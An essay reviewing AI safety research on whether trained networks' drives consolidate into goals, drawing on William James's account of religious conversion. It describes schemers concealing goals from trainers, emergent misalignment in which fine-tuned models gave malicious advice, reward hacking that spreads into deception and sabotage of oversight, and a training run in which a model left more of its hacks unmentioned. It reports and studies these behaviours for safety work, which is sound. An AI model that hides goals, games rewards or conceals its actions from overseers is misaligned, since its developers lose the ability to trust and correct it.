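Whether the shift could be sudden depends on how far goals and skills are mixed. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, however hard he tried, because his compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. If a network's goals and skills are mixed like this, a new goal would also disrupt its work, and training would have to rebuild a great deal around that goal.

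During training, a network's weights move roughly downhill in error, much as the person's state moves downhill in the threshold formula. This resemblance gives little reason to expect a jump, because the weights can vary in billions of dimensions, and a minimum in a few of them may have a way down through another.

### Hidden preparation

A drive that gradually gained more of a network's resources, as in Carlsmith's easier path, could grow for a long time before the developers noticed. This differs from James's account, in which the convert himself is unaware of the new centre as it ripens. Whether a model can report its own drives is a separate question.

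Ngo suggests that an AI might not systematise its values until it meets an unfamiliar situation, just as a politician who has promised to govern well may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning it. This would look like incubation, but the AI would have had the values all along and only started thinking about them late, without any hidden development beforehand.

A change can also escape notice because nobody has a record of the earlier state. Kokotajlo points out that an AI might come to understand its principles differently without realising it. If someone challenged its conduct, it would interpret the principle to fit, unaware that it would once have called the same conduct a violation. Converts who describe their old selves face much the same problem, but developers can keep copies of a network's weights from each stage of training and test them all with the same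 questions.

### Lasting stability

Kokotajlo expects an AI's goals to settle down as training continues. One reason is that a network changes much more in the first tenth of its training than in the rest. Another is that an AI that has learned to show its trainers what they want to see gives training little to correct. *AI 2027* compares it to a teenager who has learned to smile and nod during his parents' lectures on politics, so the lectures hardly affect his opinions. Habit and the company of other believers may keep a convert's new centre in place, but neither involves concealment.

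Carlsmith sees a flaw in this kind of protection. If a schemer would behave well in training whatever its long-term goal was, training does nothing to preserve that particular goal, and the schemer might drift from one goal to another. Ngo adds that a hidden goal which rarely affects what an AI does may be a needless complication, so training might remove it and keep the good behaviour.

A goal can also be stable only in the kinds of situations where the AI learned it. Kokotajlo compares this to two friends who seem to share all their values until they take a philosophy class and face strange thought experiments about trolleys and utopias. Their answers may depend on how the teacher words the question or on a film they saw the night before. An AI could likewise pursue consistent goals in familiar situations but act unpredictably, though still competently, in very unfamiliar ones.

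A model's weights stay fixed once training stops, whereas James could not claim that any convert was fixed in this way. The model's motives may still change during deployment, because copies of it can share notes and pass on their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that models that start out only trying to do well on whatever developers can check could develop coordinated, long-term aims this way. It advises developers not to assume that a model will keep the motives it has at the start of deployment.

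## What experiments show about drives and goals in trained networks

Researchers have found separate drives in at least one trained network, a small program that moves through mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it reached a piece of cheese. During training they always put the cheese near the top right-hand corner of the maze, so a network that headed for that corner would have earned about as much reward as one that headed for the cheese.

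Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested the network with the cheese in other places. Sometimes it went to the cheese, and sometimes it passed the cheese by and headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places divided, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the wrong guesses. The layout of the maze therefore partly determined which goal the network pursued.

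Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes from each input. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations arranged in 128 grids, and 11 of these grids tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single activation in one grid, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Moving the cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 grids did, so other parts of the network probably tracked the cheese too.

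The researchers could also alter the two drives separately. Subtracting one pattern of activations made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and adding another made it more likely to go to the top right. To their surprise, doing both at once produced both effects.

The two drives in this network stayed compartmentalised, with no sign that either was taking over. But the network was a poor test of whether drives consolidate. The drives rarely conflicted during training, because the cheese was always near the corner, so training put little pressure on the network to consolidate them. A network that only solves mazes also can't reason about its own aims, which rules out one of the two proposed routes to a single goal.

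### Consistent preferences in larger models

Researchers have looked for goals in language models by studying patterns in their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

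They then tried to explain each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the higher one. Since models do not always give the same answer, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ² around it. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is a standard function that turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. For example, if the parrot has an average value of 1, another outcome has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. The better one set of numbers predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

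The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. These models also came closer than smaller ones to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

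This is good evidence that the larger models' stated preferences form an order, but an order can contain many aims. Suppose a model gives an outcome 3 points for each person helped, 2 for each lie exposed and 1 for each tree saved. Every outcome has a single total, so the model's choices will never form a cycle, even though it has three separate aims. Kokotajlo's weighted compromise and James's "right subordination" would pass the test for the same reason. The results therefore fit integration at least as well as dominance.

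The test could also miss a model whose aims depend on context, because most of the questions had the same format. A model might rank outcomes consistently in that format but pursue different aims when it writes software. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shows how much the format can matter. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

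The study also does not show several drives becoming one goal, because it compares different models rather than following any of them through training. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to the text the models had all learned from. If they are right, a large model may have learned a fairly coherent preference ranking from human writing, without any drive having to yield to another.

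One result from Mazeika and colleagues is closer to what people worry about in scheming. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked models to rank these futures along with other outcomes. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank a future lower when the reversed preference had been strong. A model with a goal to protect should answer this way, but so might any model trained on a lot of text about people who want to keep their values. The researchers say their results do not indicate that the models actively resist such changes.

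### Inconsistent errors in longer tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different each time. To find out, they usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

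Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. A clock that is always four minutes fast has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
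|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Larger | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance. It counts as more incoherent only because its bias has fallen further than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate.

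Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

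High variance does not show that a model has rival drives, because a single goal pursued clumsily would also produce it, just as a convert who always means to be kind may often say the wrong thing. A model can also have rival drives when its variance is low. If the maze network always went to the corner in one maze and always to the cheese in another, repeating either maze would give the same result every time, and its error-incoherence would be 0 even though it had two drives.

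Neither study counts a model's goals, and their findings need not contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one choice at a time, combined the answers from many repetitions, and looked for a ranking in the result. Hägele and colleagues studied the differences between repetitions, which combining the answers smooths out, and found that they mattered most in long tasks. A model could easily have a settled ranking of outcomes and still act inconsistently over a hundred steps.

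Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their measure works only on tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the tasks they used had well-chosen objectives. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias, or consistent error, could dominate as models improve. A scheming model that behaved well in tests would also make few errors for the measure to classify.

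### Narrow training with broad effects

The closest thing to a sudden conversion in a language model is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in which users asked for programming help and received code with security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

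Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a model fine-tuned on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Because a reward score carries much less information than a set of written examples, the researchers suspected the training was drawing on something already in the model.

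To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. The one that most strongly controlled the misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

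The experiment on the original model matters most here because, if strengthening a feature is enough to make an ordinary model malicious, the pattern must have been there before fine-tuning on bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many kinds of character from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters would give the answers in the examples. A "bad boy persona" even came up in the written reasoning of some of their models.

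On this explanation, training selected an existing pattern and did not have to unify rival drives. That is closer to George Coe's explanation of sudden conversion, by suggestion and expectation, than to James's. It also partly resembles James's idea that a familiar thought can suddenly become "hot".

The models probably did not acquire a single new goal, either. Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, several connected with sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature made it get more facts wrong. Models fine-tuned on different subjects also misbehaved differently. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

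### A persona or a local effect

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They fine-tuned several open models on insecure code or bad advice and asked them 822 questions that someone could answer in a harmful way. For each question, they measured how close the original model's activations were to its average activations on the fine-tuning examples. The closer they were, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73.

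The effect of fine-tuning faded with distance from the examples, but Li and colleagues found no such pattern in a model they instructed to play an evil character, since that instruction applies to every question. If a new goal had taken over the fine-tuned model, it should have affected distant questions too, at least where a harmful answer would have served that goal.

The form of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested an earlier claim that all such models change in one common direction, a pattern of activations that produces misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).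 Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

Li and colleagues have a strong case against a complete switch of character, but a weaker one against Wang and colleagues, who describe features that can be more or less active. A toxic feature could be very active on questions close to the training examples and hardly active on others, which would produce the pattern Li and colleagues found. The two groups also studied different models. Li and colleagues used a language model for scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones (0.60), but random scoring errors are unlikely to create a link with distance from the training examples.

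Part of the effect may come from forgetting. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers that users had rated lowest produced more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers produced some. Good chemistry answers presumably contain little malice for a model to learn. New training of any kind may weaken the earlier training that made a model behave well, so that patterns it had suppressed return.

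Forgetting can't fully explain broad misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also found it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But if forgetting explains some cases, those would look more like one of James's relapses than a conversion.

### How the change develops during training

Even if emergent misalignment is not consolidation, it can show whether a network's behaviour changes gradually or all at once. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises two earlier findings. In one study, models of several families and sizes learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow range of training steps. In the other, Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after training pushed hardest on the weights. Most of that push could therefore have come before the model's writing visibly changed.

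Zhang and colleagues found a smoother relation when they compared how well models had learned their narrow task with how badly they behaved elsewhere. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the models got better at the task. The two results are compatible if a model learns most of the task in a short burst, because misalignment could then rise steadily with task performance and still jump when plotted against training time.

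Wang and colleagues found evidence of something like hidden preparation. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Models began to misbehave when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% were bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. A diary study of James's incubation would test for this pattern in people. However, each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show how one model changes over time.

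Wang and colleagues easily reversed the misalignment that training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had caused in a model. They retrained it on secure code, and almost all the misalignment was gone after 35 steps, which used fewer than 150 examples. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code. However, a model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so it had partly kept the original habit after losing most of the broader misalignment.

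James's conversions are supposed to last, but light retraining reversed this one. There could still be a threshold, because a strong enough push in the opposite direction also undoes the change in the threshold model. To test for one, researchers could raise the share of bad examples until a model becomes misaligned, then lower it during further training. If the model recovers at the same share at which it became misaligned, the change was steep but had no threshold. If it recovers only at a much lower share, there is probably a threshold.

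Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on risky financial advice under several schedules, hoping that one would teach it the advice equally well without changing the rest of its behaviour. None of the schedules made a meaningful difference. The researchers cite another study, by Soligo and colleagues, in which training produced general misalignment more easily than misalignment in one subject only, and the general kind was more stable.

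This is the best evidence here for Ngo's view that training favours broad and simple tendencies over narrow ones, but it supports only part of his theory. The models came to give bad answers more widely, which doesn't show that they planned to achieve anything. The experiments also didn't start with several known drives and track each one. Researchers could do that by training a network on two rewards that sometimes conflict, saving copies during training, and testing every copy on the same set of new conflicts. If the drives consolidated, later copies would settle those conflicts in favour of one goal, including in situations unlike any in training.

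### Cheating that goes unmentioned

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted, such as by altering a test so that faulty code passes. It is a more realistic starting point than deliberately bad advice, because models learn it by accident. Li and colleagues list it among the kinds of training known to produce emergent misalignment, citing a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic.

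Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model still scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive, made up more facts and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active. One drive seems to have become somewhat more general by spreading to similar situations, but it is still far from a single goal that governs everything.

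A small training run at Google suggests that pressure on a model's written reasoning can hide a drive instead of removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was not part of any production model. Training acted directly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent there. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

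Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% increase applies to shortcuts themselves, which is only roughly what Google measured.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, shortcuts that the model doesn't mention roughly quadruple, while those it does mention fall by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure is probably why it left more of them unmentioned.

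The suppression in Google's run differs from a convert's suppression of a desire, because the model apparently acted on its tendency more than before and only wrote about it less. The Rat Man is a closer parallel, since he disowned his hatred but it continued to shape what he did.

Training lowers the chance of whatever it penalises, and dropping a few words from the reasoning may have been an easier change than solving the problems honestly. The result therefore does not show that the model had a hidden goal or meant to conceal anything. But anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was giving up shortcuts when it was probably taking more of them.
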